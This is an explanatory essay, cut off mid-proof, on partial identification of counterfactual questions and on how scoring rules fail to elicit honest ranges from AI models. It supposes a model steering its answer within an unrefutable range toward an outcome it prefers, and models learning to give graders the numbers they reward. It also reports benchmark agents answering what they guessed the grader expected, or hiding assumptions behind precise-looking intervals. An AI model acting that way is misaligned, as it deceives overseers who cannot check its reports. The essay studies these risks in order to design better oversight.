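# Asking AI models for ranges instead of single answers to counterfactual questions

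## Why the data fix only a range for a counterfactual answer

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened if the facts had been different. Would this patient have recovered without the drug? Would the worker have found a job without the training course? Such questions come up in medicine, product-liability cases and the evaluation of social programmes, and people can now ask AI models to answer them.

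A patient either takes a drug or does not, so nobody can observe both outcomes. Data from many patients help, but they often narrow the counterfactual answer only to a range, and more data of the same kind will not narrow it further. Statisticians and econometricians (economists who specialise in statistical methods) call the study of such ranges partial identification.

A model that must give a single number, called a point report, can pick any number in the range and nobody can prove it wrong. One remedy is to ask for a set-valued report, which gives the whole range and the assumptions behind it. An overseer (the person or system that grades the model's report) then grades the range. It is an open question whether this removes the model's freedom to steer the answer or only moves that freedom into the choice of assumptions.

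### A drug trial

Suppose a large trial randomly assigns patients to a drug or to no drug, and 60% recover with the drug while 40% recover without it. What share of patients would recover with the drug but not without it?

The tempting answer is 20%, the gap between the two recovery rates. That is only the lowest answer the trial permits. To see why, sort the patients into four response types. Some recover either way, and some never recover. Some recover only with the drug, so it helps them. And some recover only without it, so it harms them. Random assignment gives both halves of a large trial practically the same mix of types. In the half with the drug, the patients who recover are the "either way" type plus the helped. In the half without it, they are the "either way" type plus the harmed. So:

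either way + helped = 60%

either way + harmed = 40%

Subtracting one line from the other removes the "either way" patients, so the share helped minus the share harmed is 20%, whatever the mix. *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) gives the same rule in general form: the share harmed equals the share helped minus the average effect.

The trial therefore fixes a difference between two shares and leaves their size open. The share harmed cannot fall below zero, so the share helped is at least 20%. It cannot exceed 60% either, because only 60% recover with the drug at all. Both ends are possible, and so is everything in between:

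| Population | Recover either way | Never recover | Helped | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug harms nobody | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Drug harms some | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Drug harms as many as the trial permits | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |

Every row produces the same trial, 60% against 40%. Write p₁ for the recovery rate with the drug and p₀ for the rate without it, and the general formula for the share helped is

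max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share helped ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

The term 1 − p₀ is there because the drug can only help people who would not have recovered without it. In this trial, 1 − p₀ also happens to equal 60%.

To a patient, the rows of the table describe very different drugs. Mueller and Pearl give the example of a trial in which 10% of people die in each group. The drug may have no effect on anyone's survival, or it may save 10% of people and kill another 10%. If it also relieves pain for a while, everybody would want the harmless drug, but only people in unbearable pain or desperate for a cure would risk taking the other one. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives a commercial example, in which a company shows some users an old web page and others a new one, and half of the users in each group click. The new page may have changed nobody's behaviour, or it may have led half of the users to click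 when they otherwise wouldn't have and stopped the other half from clicking.

The response types treat each patient's outcome under each treatment as settled in advance, but recovery may be partly luck. Allowing for luck does not change the range, because Watson and Beckers (2026) proved in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* that causal models with irreducible chance can generate exactly the same joint distributions of treatment and outcomes as models without it. Chance matters only if we add assumptions about it. If we assume that no hidden trait of the patients affects recovery and that all the remaining variation is luck, which the trial cannot confirm, their formula gives a single number for the share helped, 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

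### Other data, other range

Enrolling more patients in a trial doesn't narrow the range, but recording more about each patient can. Kallus applies the formula separately to groups of people who look alike in the data and averages the results. Suppose half of the patients in the trial carry some blood marker. Among carriers, 90% recover with the drug and 10% without it; among the rest, 30% recover with it and 70% without. The overall rates are still 60% and 40%, but the drug must now help between 80% and 90% of carriers and between 0% and 30% of the others. Averaged over all patients, the range is 40% to 60%, which excludes the 20% that was possible without the marker data.

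Such detail rarely narrows the range to a single value. Kallus proved that trial data determine the share of people harmed only when, within each group of people who look alike in the data, everyone has the same outcome under at least one of the two treatments.

Records of what people do when they choose for themselves can narrow the range further. Mueller and Pearl invent a drug that raises men's survival in a randomised trial from 21% to 49%. From the trial alone, it saves between 28% and 49% of men. They then add a survey of men who decide for themselves, in which 70% take the drug and 70% survive among takers and non-takers alike. So 70% of men survive under free choice, although only 21% would survive if nobody took the drug. At least 49% of men must therefore have taken it and survived only because of it. The share cannot be higher than 49%, since no more than that would survive if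 everyone took the drug. The drug therefore saves exactly 49% of men and, by the subtraction rule, kills 21%.

Learning this much from a survey requires assuming that the men in it come from the same population as the men in the trial, and that the drug works the same way whether a patient chose it or a researcher assigned it. Mueller and Pearl themselves note that clinical experts rarely rely on this assumption, because taking part in a study changes people's fears and expectations, and because trials recruit by strict health criteria.

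### The identified set

Stating this exactly requires a causal model that covers both what happened and what would have happened. The usual choice is the structural causal model. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) defines it by four parts: the variables of interest, a set of unobserved background variables, a function for each variable of interest that computes its value from its causes and the background, and a probability distribution over the background. In the drug trial, the variables of interest are treatment X and recovery Y, and the background consists of the coin toss that assigns the treatment and the patient's response type.

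To find out what would have happened to a patient under the other treatment, one replaces the function for X with that treatment's value, keeps the patient's background the same, and recomputes Y. Y₁ is the result with the drug, and Y₀ is the result without it. The answer to the question about the trial is then the probability that Y₁ is recovery and Y₀ is not.

Now let P be the distribution of the observable data, A the assumptions, and Q(M) the answer that a model M gives to the question. The identified set contains all answers compatible with P and A:

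I(P, A) = { Q(M) : M satisfies A and M generates P }

In the trial, P consists of the two recovery rates and the share of patients who got the drug. A consists of the assumptions that assignment was random, that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's recovery, and that each patient's recorded outcome is the one that goes with the treatment received. I(P, A) then runs from 20% to 60%, and it includes every value in between because some mixture of the top and bottom populations in the table produces each one.

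A reported range R is valid if it contains the whole identified set, so that R ⊇ I(P, A). It is sharp if it equals that set, so that R = I(P, A). For the drug trial, "0% to 100%" is valid but useless, and "10% to 70%" is valid but wider than necessary. "30% to 50%" is not valid because it leaves out answers that the trial permits. In the survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) uses the term "outer region" for a valid range that may not be sharp. Analysts often settle for an outer region because it is easier to compute, and it may be enough to answer a practical question, such as whether a policy does harm on average.

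To prove that a range is sharp, we must show two things for each end: no model compatible with the data gives an answer beyond it, and at least one compatible model, called a witness model, reaches it. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, call these soundness and attainability. In the trial, the top and bottom rows of the table establish attainability.

The identified set depends on both A and P. A stronger assumption removes models from the collection, so the range can only shrink or stay the same. Adding monotonicity, the assumption that the drug harms nobody, narrows the range to the single value 20%. Dropping random assignment can only widen the range or leave it unchanged. The range of 20% to 60% is what these data and assumptions jointly allow, not a property of the drug, so it is incomplete when quoted without A.

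### Where the idea comes from

The method of bounding a quantity that can't be determined exactly is about a century old. Molinari traces it to Corrado Gini in 1921 and Ragnar Frisch in 1934, who bounded the slope of a regression line when the measurements contain errors. In probability theory, Wassily Hoeffding in 1940 and Maurice Fréchet in 1951 bounded the joint distribution of two quantities when only the distribution of each is known. The drug trial likewise shows how many patients recover with the drug and how many recover without it, but not how many would recover either way.

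The economist Charles Manski built a research programme on how much one can learn about an average effect when nobody randomised the treatment, beginning with work such as *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1989), which appeared as a journal article in 1990. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025), a thesis that compares bounding methods, restates the worst-case formula. Suppose half of the patients choose the drug, and 60% of them recover against 40% of the rest. Without the drug, all or none of the people who chose it might have recovered, and with the drug, all or none of the others might have. The average effect could then lie anywhere from −40 to +60 percentage points. Manski's worst-case range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so the raw rates alone can never establish even the direction of the effect. Randomisation does identify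 the average effect, which was +20 points in the trial.

*Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments*, a working paper on job-training trials by Clements, Heckman and Smith, showed that even ideal randomised experiments generally determine only the mean impact of a programme and not how the impact varies across people, so randomisation does not settle who benefits.

*Counterfactual Probabilities*, a 1994 paper by the computer scientists Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl (Balke and Pearl, 2013, the date of the online copy), describes two friends, Ann and Bob. When Ann goes to a party, Bob goes too nine times in ten, and when she stays away, he stays away nine times in ten. Tonight neither is there. Would Bob have come if Ann had? His attendance record fits two explanations that give different answers. If he misses her parties only when he is ill or busy, the answer is 90%. If he misses them only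 when he is angry with her, and then does the opposite of whatever she does, the answer is 100%, because his absence tonight proves that he is not angry.

They listed every way Bob could respond to Ann, which gives the same four types as in the drug trial, and treated the share of each type as an unknown. They then searched all combinations of shares that fit the record for the smallest and largest answers. This search is often a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. For trials in which some patients ignore their assignment, they noted that the earlier bounds by Manski and by the epidemiologist James Robins were wider than necessary.

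Six years later, Jin Tian and Pearl used this method to derive explicit formulas, including the one for the drug trial. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013, again the date of the online copy) also covers questions about people whose outcome is already known, such as how likely it is that someone who took a drug and fell ill would have stayed healthy without it. Courts ask this when they decide who is liable. The ranges are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without stronger assumptions or more data.

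The results above apply only to yes-or-no treatments and outcomes. Shu and Li have proved sharp formulas for treatments and outcomes with any finite number of values, when both trial data and records of free choices are available. Bellot has released a software package, partialid, that takes a question, a list of assumptions and a data table, and returns the two ends of the range and a flag showing whether the range is sharp.

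### Why nobody can refute a point report

Suppose an overseer asks an AI model the drug question and the model answers "35%". A larger trial could not show this to be wrong, because even one ten times as large would return 60% and 40% again. Following up individual patients would not help either. As Dawid and Senn (2023) stress in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, we cannot know a treatment's effect on a patient even after seeing the outcome, because the effect is the difference between two outcomes and only one of them occurred. The trial results rule out answers of 10% or 70%, but they fit a population in which the drug helps 21% or 59% of patients just as well as one in which it helps 35%.

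This holds only for the data at hand. The blood marker would have shown that an answer of 20% was wrong, and a survey might rule out other answers. Until somebody collects such data, every answer inside the range passes every check.

When the data fix only a range, they don't show which point in it is correct. This is a nuisance for a human reader, and a worse problem when developers train models on rewards for good answers. An overseer who can't identify the correct answer has to reward something else, perhaps how plausible the number sounds or how close it is to what the overseer already believed, and the model then learns which numbers its graders like.

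A model with a preference about the outcome can choose the answer that supports it. If it favours approval of the drug, it can answer that the drug helps 20% and harms nobody. If it favours a ban, it can answer that the drug harms 40%. Each answer is true of some population that fits the trial data, so an auditor who checks the arithmetic finds no mistake. Even an unintended habit of choosing the low end, learned in training, would bias every decision based on the model's answers in the same direction.

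### What a set-valued report contains

The range on its own is not enough, since the same question has different ranges under different data and assumptions. A full set-valued report on the drug trial would read roughly like this:

- Question: for what share of the trial population does the drug make the difference between recovering and not?
- Data: recovery rates in the two groups of the trial, 60% and 40%. No patient characteristics and no records from outside the trial.
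- Assumptions: assignment was random; one patient's treatment does not affect another's recovery; each recorded outcome belongs to the treatment received.
- Range: 20% to 60%, sharp.
- Grounds: the share helped minus the share harmed is 20%; at least 0% suffer harm; at most 60% recover with the drug; populations exist that reach both ends.

The question needs exact wording because similar questions have different answers. In the same trial, "How many does the drug harm?" has a range of 0% to 40%, while "What is the average effect?" has a single answer, 20 points. The entry for data matters because a model could leave out the blood marker and report the wider range, which would still be sharp for the data it chose. The grounds let the overseer check the range without trusting the model.

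Molinari describes a practice in econometrics that would make the report longer but more useful. The analyst starts with the range the data give with almost no assumptions, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how each changes the range. Readers can then see which part of a narrow answer comes from the data and which comes from the analyst's assumptions.

### Intervals that are not the identified set

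Several other things in statistics also look like "from 20% to 60%", and an overseer who confuses them will grade the wrong object.

A confidence interval expresses sampling error, which arises from chance in which patients enter the trial. With 1,000 patients in each group, an observed recovery rate of 60% is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way. With 100,000 in each group, that falls to about 0.3 points. The identified set does not shrink as the trial grows, because its definition already takes P as known exactly. A real trial has both kinds of uncertainty, and Kallus builds confidence intervals around the ends of the range. For the drug trial with 1,000 patients per group, a cautious analyst would report something like 16% to 63%. With 100,000 per group, the reported range would be close to 20% to 60%, and adding more patients could not narrow it beyond that.

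A Bayesian credible interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believed beforehand, and contains the answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%, after she has updated on the data. The data let her estimate the recovery rates, but once those are known, her beliefs about where in the range the answer lies still depend entirely on her prior. Suppose that, given the recovery rates, she finds every value from 20% to 60% equally likely. Then her central 90% credible interval runs from 22% to 58%, even if the trial is infinitely large. This interval excludes 20%, which is the correct answer if the drug harms nobody. An analyst who believes that drugs seldom do harm might get an interval of 20% to 25% from the same trial.

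Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, proved a general version of this. In large samples, the Bayesian interval built from the most probable values excludes part of the estimated identified set, while the usual confidence sets extend beyond it. They recommend that analysts who publish a credible interval also publish the estimated identified set and information about the prior over the values in that set. If an AI model reports a credible interval as the range, its answer depends on a prior that it hasn't listed among its assumptions.

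A credal set is a set of probability distributions that represents the belief of a forecaster who does not want to commit to a single probability. For example, a forecaster might be asked whether the drug makes the difference for one patient picked at random from the trial population. The answer is yes or no, so it cannot be a range of percentages. But a forecaster who knows only the trial, and declines to favour any part of the identified set, can hold all probabilities of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.6 at once as her credal set.

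## Interval scores and the outcome they need

The interval score is statisticians' standard way to grade a reported range. Robert Winkler proposed it in 1972, and organisers of large forecasting competitions on energy, retail sales and COVID-19 have used versions of it. It is a natural first choice for an overseer who wants ranges from an AI model.

The forecaster reports an interval from a to b and aims for it to contain the outcome with probability 1 − α. Choosing α = 0.1 asks for a 90% interval. Once the outcome y is known, the interval score is

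score = (b − a) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

and a lower score is better. The first term charges for width. The second charges for a miss in proportion to its size, and is zero if y lies inside.

Suppose a forecaster predicts what share of a hospital's patients will recover next month, and reports 0.55 to 0.65 as her 90% interval. If the share is 0.60, her score is the interval's width, 0.10, where lower is better. If the share is 0.50, it falls 0.05 outside the interval. At α = 0.1 that distance is multiplied by 20 and added to the width, so her score is 0.10 + 1.00 = 1.10. An interval of 0 to 1 would never miss, but it would score 1.00 every time.

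### Why the best report has equal tails

If the forecaster raises the lower end of her interval by 0.01, the narrower width always reduces her penalty by 0.01. But whenever the outcome falls below the lower end, her miss is 0.01 larger, which adds 0.20 to her penalty. These changes balance on average when the chance of an outcome below the lower end is 5%. The same reasoning applies to the upper end, so her best report leaves 5% of her probability below the interval and 5% above it, or α/2 on each side in general. Statisticians call this the equal-tailed interval.

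A score elicits a feature of a forecaster's belief if she expects a better score from reporting that feature truthfully than from reporting anything else. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) examines which kinds of interval a score can elicit. The equal-tailed interval can be elicited because its ends are quantiles (here the 5th and 95th percentiles), and scores that elicit single quantiles have long existed. Winkler's score is the sum of two such scores.

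Many other sums would also work, but most have awkward properties. Brehmer and Gneiting proved that Winkler's score is essentially the only choice if the score must treat misses above and below the interval alike and stay the same when the interval and the outcome shift by the same amount. Their result also holds if we replace the second requirement with the requirement that the score is smooth and changes in proportion when we change the units of measurement.

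For a modal interval, the overseer fixes a length in advance, and the forecaster places an interval of that length where it is most likely to contain the outcome. Brehmer and Gneiting found that a score can elicit this kind of interval too, and that essentially the only one that does so counts hits and misses. Modal intervals are little use for counterfactual questions, because the overseer would have to fix the width of the range before asking, when the aim is to find out how wide it is.

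Many people would say that a 90% interval ought to be the shortest interval with a 90% chance of containing the outcome. Brehmer and Gneiting showed that no score elicits this shortest interval across many of the classes of distributions that forecasters use. An example that they take from Frongillo and Kash explains why. Consider two beliefs about an outcome:

- Belief A puts 90% of the probability evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 10% evenly between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1.
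- Belief B puts 90% evenly between 0 and 2, and again 10% between 2 and 5. The shortest 90% interval is 0 to 2.

Suppose a forecaster is almost sure of A but gives B a tiny weight. Slightly less than 90% of her probability lies between 0 and 1, so her shortest 90% interval jumps to 0 to 2, however small the weight on B. Her expected score for any interval is a weighted average of its expected scores under A and B, so it changes only gradually with that weight. Under A, "0 to 1" must have a better expected score than "0 to 2". It therefore still has a better expected score when the weight on B is small enough, even though the correct answer is now "0 to 2". Brehmer and Gneiting left open whether a suitable score exists for some narrower families of distributions, such as mixtures of normal distributions.

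Even for the equal-tailed interval, several reports can tie for the best expected score when outcomes are whole numbers. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, and the overseer asks for an 80% interval. The reports "1 to 2", "0 to 2", "1 to 3" and "0 to 3" all have an expected score of 3, though the first contains the outcome 80% of the time and the last always contains it. A model could therefore look more confident or more cautious by choosing a narrower or wider interval, without changing its expected score.

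An identified set has no probability level such as 90% or 95%. The most similar of these intervals is the one we get as α shrinks towards zero, which covers every outcome the forecaster thinks possible. Brehmer and Gneiting note that no score with finite values elicits this full range, and similar obstacles arise for reported sets in general. We can see why from the arithmetic above. Stretching the interval to include a very unlikely outcome always adds to the score's width penalty, but it avoids a finite penalty only in the rare cases when that outcome occurs.

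### No outcome to compare with

These results all assume that y is eventually observed, as next month's recovery rate will be. Nobody can ever observe the share of patients whom the drug helps, so the formula can't be evaluated for it.

An overseer might substitute another value for y, such as the average effect, 0.20, which the trial does measure. But the average effect is only the lowest share consistent with the trial's results. A model that always reported the average effect as a single point would get a perfect score of zero, and would have learned to assume that drugs never harm anyone. If the overseer used an expert's estimate instead, the score would measure agreement with the expert.

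Later data sometimes determine the answer, as the survey of men who chose for themselves did in Mueller and Pearl's invented example. A model that answered before the survey could be scored afterwards. But data this informative are rare, and scoring this way would also give the model the wrong incentive. If it expected the survey to give a high figure, its best answer would be a narrow interval near 49%, even though the trial alone allowed values as low as 28%. The overseer, who asked what the trial shows, would get a forecast of the survey instead.

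### Grading on simulated worlds

The obvious remedy is to train and test models on simulated data, where the true answer is known. A program creates imaginary patients and gives each one an outcome with the drug and an outcome without it. It then assigns half of them to the drug and shows the model the trial results. The program keeps the true share helped as y, so the interval score works as intended.

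It works as intended, but it doesn't elicit the identified set. Suppose every simulated world produces the same trial results as before, so the identified set is always 0.20 to 0.60. Suppose also that the program spreads the true share evenly over that range and that the overseer uses α = 0.1.

A model that reports the full range never misses, so its score is the width, 0.40. A model that reports 0.22 to 0.58 gives a range of width 0.36. It misses in one world out of ten, by 0.01 on average, so the penalty of 20 per unit adds 0.1 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.02. Its expected score is 0.38, which is lower and therefore better than the score for the correct answer, the full range. It gets this better score by leaving out values that the trial permits.

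This best-scoring report is also the 90% credible interval of a Bayesian analyst who considers every value in the range equally likely. The simulator's code now serves as her prior, and a reader of the model's answer will not see that code.

The result is more extreme for a different program, in which 96% of worlds have a true share of exactly 0.20 and the remaining 4% are spread evenly over the range. The single point 0.20 has no width and misses in 4% of worlds, by 0.20 on average, so its expected score is 0.04 × 0.20 × 20 = 0.16. The full range still scores 0.40. A model scores best here by giving only the number 0.20, which implies that the drug harms nobody.

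| Report | True share spread evenly | 96% of worlds at exactly 0.20, the rest spread evenly | 10% of worlds at each end, the rest spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.60 (the identified set) | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.40** |
| 0.22 to 0.58 | **0.38** | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 0.20 alone | 4.00 | **0.16** | 4.00 |

The numbers are expected scores at α = 0.1, with the best of the three reports in bold. All three columns use the same trial data and identified set. They differ only in how often each true share occurs, and this determines which report scores best. A model trained on these scores learns how often its simulator produces each answer.

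The last column shows that a designer can make the full range score best, but she has to place at least 5% of the worlds at each end. To do that, she must already know where the ends are for every question she uses. If she knows them, she can grade a report by its distance from the two ends and doesn't need a simulated outcome.

Asking for higher confidence only partly helps. At α = 0.01, the penalty for a miss is 200 per unit. When the true share is spread evenly, the best report becomes 0.202 to 0.598, which scores 0.398, compared with 0.400 for the full range. In the lopsided simulator, the best report becomes 0.20 to 0.55, which scores 0.375. This report is much better than a single point, but it still omits part of the range that the trial permits.

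An ordinary program can easily produce 100% instead of 96%. A natural way to simulate the trial is to draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for each patient, who recovers with the drug if u is below 0.6 and without it if u is below 0.4. Everyone who recovers without the drug then also recovers with it, so the drug harms nobody and the share helped is 0.20 in every world. If the program draws a fresh random number for each of the two outcomes, the share helped is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If it uses u for the outcome with the drug and 1 − u for the outcome without it, the share is 0.60. All three versions generate the same trial results. A programmer could pick one without noticing the choice, and a model trained on the first would learn to report exactly 0.20 and score perfectly.

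Combining many different programs doesn't solve this, because the combination also produces each true share with some frequency, and those frequencies determine the best interval. Nobody has data to show which frequencies are right, since the trial results fit all of them.

Simulated truth is a much fairer outcome to score against when the data determine the answer. All three versions of the program give an average effect of 0.20, and a careful analyst with enough data would find that value whichever version generated the trial. Statisticians call such a quantity identifiable. The largest recent test of AI models' causal intervals uses simulated truth, and only for identifiable quantities.

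### How well models state intervals when an answer exists

Nobody can check a range for a counterfactual question against an outcome, so it makes sense to look first at how models do on questions with known answers. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built a test called FermiEval from 1,000 questions of the kind used in the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. Each question calls for an estimate to the nearest power of ten. One asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). They asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for intervals at stated confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%. They used 500 questions to fit corrections and the other 500 to test them.

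The intervals meant to contain the answer 99% of the time contained it about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level made almost no difference. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave intervals that contained the answer 63% of the time when asked for 90% confidence, 59% when asked for 95%, and 64% when asked for 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if each answer drew on only a slice of its probability distribution and left out the tails. If so, prompting it for a wider interval will not help much.

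A statistical correction called conformal prediction did help. The analyst takes a set of questions with known answers and measures how far each answer falls outside or inside the model's interval. She then finds the margin that would have been enough for, say, 99% of those questions and widens every new interval by that margin at both ends. After this correction, all the models' intervals contained the true answer about as often as their stated levels required. The average interval score at the 99% level fell by 59%, and for GPT-4o-mini it fell from 238 to 109. Wider intervals can therefore score much better when the original ones miss too often.

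Like the score, the correction requires known answers, which counterfactual questions lack. It guarantees coverage only if the new questions resemble those used to calibrate it. An overseer could calibrate on simulated worlds, but in the lopsided simulator the single point 0.20 is correct in 96% of worlds, so the procedure would not widen it at the 90% level.

The FermiEval models were small, and better models have followed. Some evidence suggests that models trained to reason at length estimate their own uncertainty more accurately. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. In one of the tests, the model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The correct probability comes from American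 life tables. The five reasoning models stated an average probability of 53.5%, when the correct average was 54.2%. The six chat models stated an average of 66.5%, when the correct average was 52.8%.

Averages like these can hide errors that cancel out. For the narrowest range, one year either way, the eleven models together gave a probability of 34.2%, but the true figure was 9.6%. On easier questions they tended to be underconfident. Michael and colleagues point out that people show the same pattern.

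### Causal intervals from current agents

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested intervals on much newer models. It asked about causal quantities, whereas age at death and pennies in Pennsylvania have little to do with cause and effect. For each problem, its software generates a hidden structural causal model, a table of data drawn from that model, and a story that describes the variables and what influences what. An agent (a language model that can run commands on a computer) reads the story, analyses the data and gives an answer. Because the software generated the hidden model, it can compute the true effect and check whether the story and the data are enough to determine it.

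Twelve agents took part, five based on closed models and seven on models that anyone can download. Each took both exams three times. The "realistic" exam has 100 tasks, in a mix based largely on published causal studies and other existing collections. The "hard" exam has 200 tasks and concentrates on causal effects and on whether the data can determine them. In most of its data tasks, the agent gets noisy measurements of some key variables and their true values for only a small fraction of the rows.

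Leban and colleagues used the interval score with α = 0.05 when an effect was identifiable and the task called for an interval. At that setting, the penalty for a miss is 40 per unit of distance between the interval and the true value. They rescaled the scores and capped each one at 10 when averaging, so that one very bad interval could not dominate a model's result. When the effect was not identifiable, the only correct response was to decline to give a number.

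The intervals were far too narrow. Across both exams, the agents' 95% intervals contained the true effect 39% of the time (56% on the realistic exam and 37% on the hard one). Measurement noise accounts for only part of this shortfall, since coverage was 29% where the noise was worst and reached just 79% where the agents saw every relevant variable directly.

In 72.5% of the misses, the agent's estimate and the middle of its interval were both close to the true effect, but the interval was too narrow. A typical one would have needed to be 2.7 times as wide. GLM 5.3 would have needed intervals 1.8 times as wide, while GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 26B would have needed six to eight times the width. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the best of the twelve agents at deciding which questions the data could answer, but it came fourth on the hard exam because of its intervals.

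The agents that failed had mostly used textbook methods for computing an interval, which usually allow for chance in the sample but assume that the chosen statistical model is correct. The agents that succeeded used much the same methods, so the choice of method can't fully explain the failures. In one task, however, the modelling assumptions clearly mattered more than chance in the sample. A background variable almost completely determined who received the treatment, so few treated and untreated cases were alike, and any estimate had to extrapolate. The true effect was 0.42. Adjusting for the variable with a straight line or a simple curve gave 0.34 to 0.41, and a more flexible curve gave 0.11. Claude Opus 4.8's three attempts gave 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82, and an interval around any one of these estimates would not have shown how much they varied.

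This effect was identifiable in principle, so unlimited data would have been enough to determine it. The agents made a more basic error when they treated effects that were not identifiable as if they were. Leban and colleagues examined every valid but incorrect answer that agents gave to right-or-wrong questions and found this error in 59% of them.

Most of those errors involved an instrument, which is a variable that influences who gets the treatment and affects the outcome in no other way. In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation. Whether they irrigate depends on the subsidy and on how permeable their soil is, which nobody measures. Irrigation increases erosion, and soil permeability also affects it. The subsidy is an instrument, and under a further assumption it reveals the effect of irrigation on farmers whom the subsidy persuades to irrigate, but not the average effect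 over all farmers, because irrigation may affect the others differently.

Seven of the twelve agents got this wrong in all three attempts, and their recorded reasoning shows several reasons for the mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 recognized that the average effect would be identifiable if the relationships were linear, then assumed they were, although the story never mentions linearity. Kimi K2.6 concluded that the subsidy might not identify the average effect, but gave the opposite answer because it guessed that the question came from a course or dataset "where they expect" it. Gemini 3.1 Pro started with the same mistake, but corrected itself after recalling that an instrument normally yields only the bounds that Balke and Pearl derived.

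In another task, the agent had to give a 95% interval for an effect that the data did not determine. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that the effect was not identifiable without further assumptions, but then assumed that the treatment has the same effect on everyone and computed an estimate from an instrument that explained less than 1% of the variation in treatment. The interval it submitted looked precise but rested on that assumption as much as on the data.

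Agents also often failed to abstain when they should have. Leban and colleagues calculated the rate of this error among tasks where abstaining was correct or where an agent abstained wrongly. On the realistic exam, the rate was 4% for GPT-6 Astra and 22% to 65% for the other eleven agents. On the hard exam, it was zero for GPT-6 Astra and 9% to 48% for the others. The opposite mistake, abstaining when the question could be answered from the data, was rarer overall but accounted for 41% of GPT-5.5's reasoning errors.

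These results bear only indirectly on set-valued reports. The intervals that Leban and colleagues scored are for identifiable effects, so they express sampling and measurement error. An agent could learn to state them perfectly and still not know how to work out an identified set. The failures to abstain are more relevant, because an agent that gives one number for a non-identifiable effect makes a point report that nobody could refute outside a simulation.

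CausalDS cannot show whether the agents would have done better if asked for the whole range, because when an effect is not identifiable, an agent that returns bounds gets a zero for failing to abstain. Leban and colleagues list this among the benchmark's limitations and describe it as a deliberate policy. In a task with an instrument and a yes-or-no outcome, an agent that derived the correct bounds would get the same grade as one that submitted an arbitrary number. Training models on these grades would teach them not to report the range.

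## Scoring rules for reported sets

Winkler designed the interval score for quantities that somebody eventually observes, so its failure on identified sets might only mean that it is unsuited to them. Statisticians and philosophers have studied the more general question of whether any scoring rule makes it best to report a whole set honestly.

For a single probability, many rules do this. The best known is the Brier score. A forecaster gives a probability q that the next patient will recover, and her penalty is (1 − q)² if the patient recovers and q² if not. If she really believes the probability is p, her expected penalty is

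p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster expects no report to score better than her honest one, and strictly proper if she expects every other report to score worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. If she believes an event has probability p and reports q, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q = p. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) review the large family of strictly proper rules in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

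Now suppose she believes only that the probability lies somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2011; journal version 2012) begins with a natural extension of the Brier score. It uses whichever end of her interval is more favourable: the upper end if the patient recovers and the lower end if not. The problem is that a report of "0 to 1" then never receives a penalty. If we add a penalty equal to the interval's width, her honest report receives a total penalty of 1/16 + 1/2 = 9/16 whatever happens, while the single number 0.5 receives only 1/4.

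A smaller penalty on width still rewards misreporting, but it favours a different interval. At a quarter of a point per unit of width, "0.25 to 0.75" receives a total penalty of 0.1875, which is lower than for any other interval centred on 0.5, so a forecaster who believes "0.4 to 0.6" gains by widening her report, and one who believes "0 to 1" gains by narrowing hers.

### Two impossibility theorems

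Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that no adjustment of this kind can succeed, because no scoring rule is strictly proper under the following conditions. The forecaster's belief is a closed, convex set of probabilities, which for a single event is an interval that includes its endpoints. The score is a single real number that changes continuously as the endpoints of the reported interval move. The theorem also makes two mild assumptions about how the forecaster chooses. If her interval shrinks to a single probability, she minimises her expected penalty. If one report's penalty is no larger than another's whatever the outcome, she doesn't reject the first in favour of the second.

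*Scoring imprecise credences*, by the philosophers Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, gives a short proof of a slightly more general version. The proof starts with the penalties that apply when the patient recovers. An interval has two ends that can move separately, but a penalty is a single number, and no continuous function can give every point of a two-dimensional region its own number. So two different intervals must have the same penalty if the patient recovers. If the patient doesn't recover, one of them has a penalty no higher than the other's, so it is at least as good in both cases. A forecaster who believes the other interval can therefore report this one instead without getting a higher penalty in either case.

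Giving up continuity helps little. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler showed that a strictly proper rule would need discontinuities arbitrarily close to every interval. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) proved a related theorem in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* without assuming continuity. They use a stricter definition of a proper rule, in which an honest report must do at least as well as any other report under every probability distribution in the forecaster's set. They show that no rule is strictly proper in this sense, and that only a rule that gives every report the same score can be proper (Theorem 4.2).

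For the proof, let E(R; p) be the expected penalty of report R when the outcome follows the distribution p, and let P be any set that contains p.

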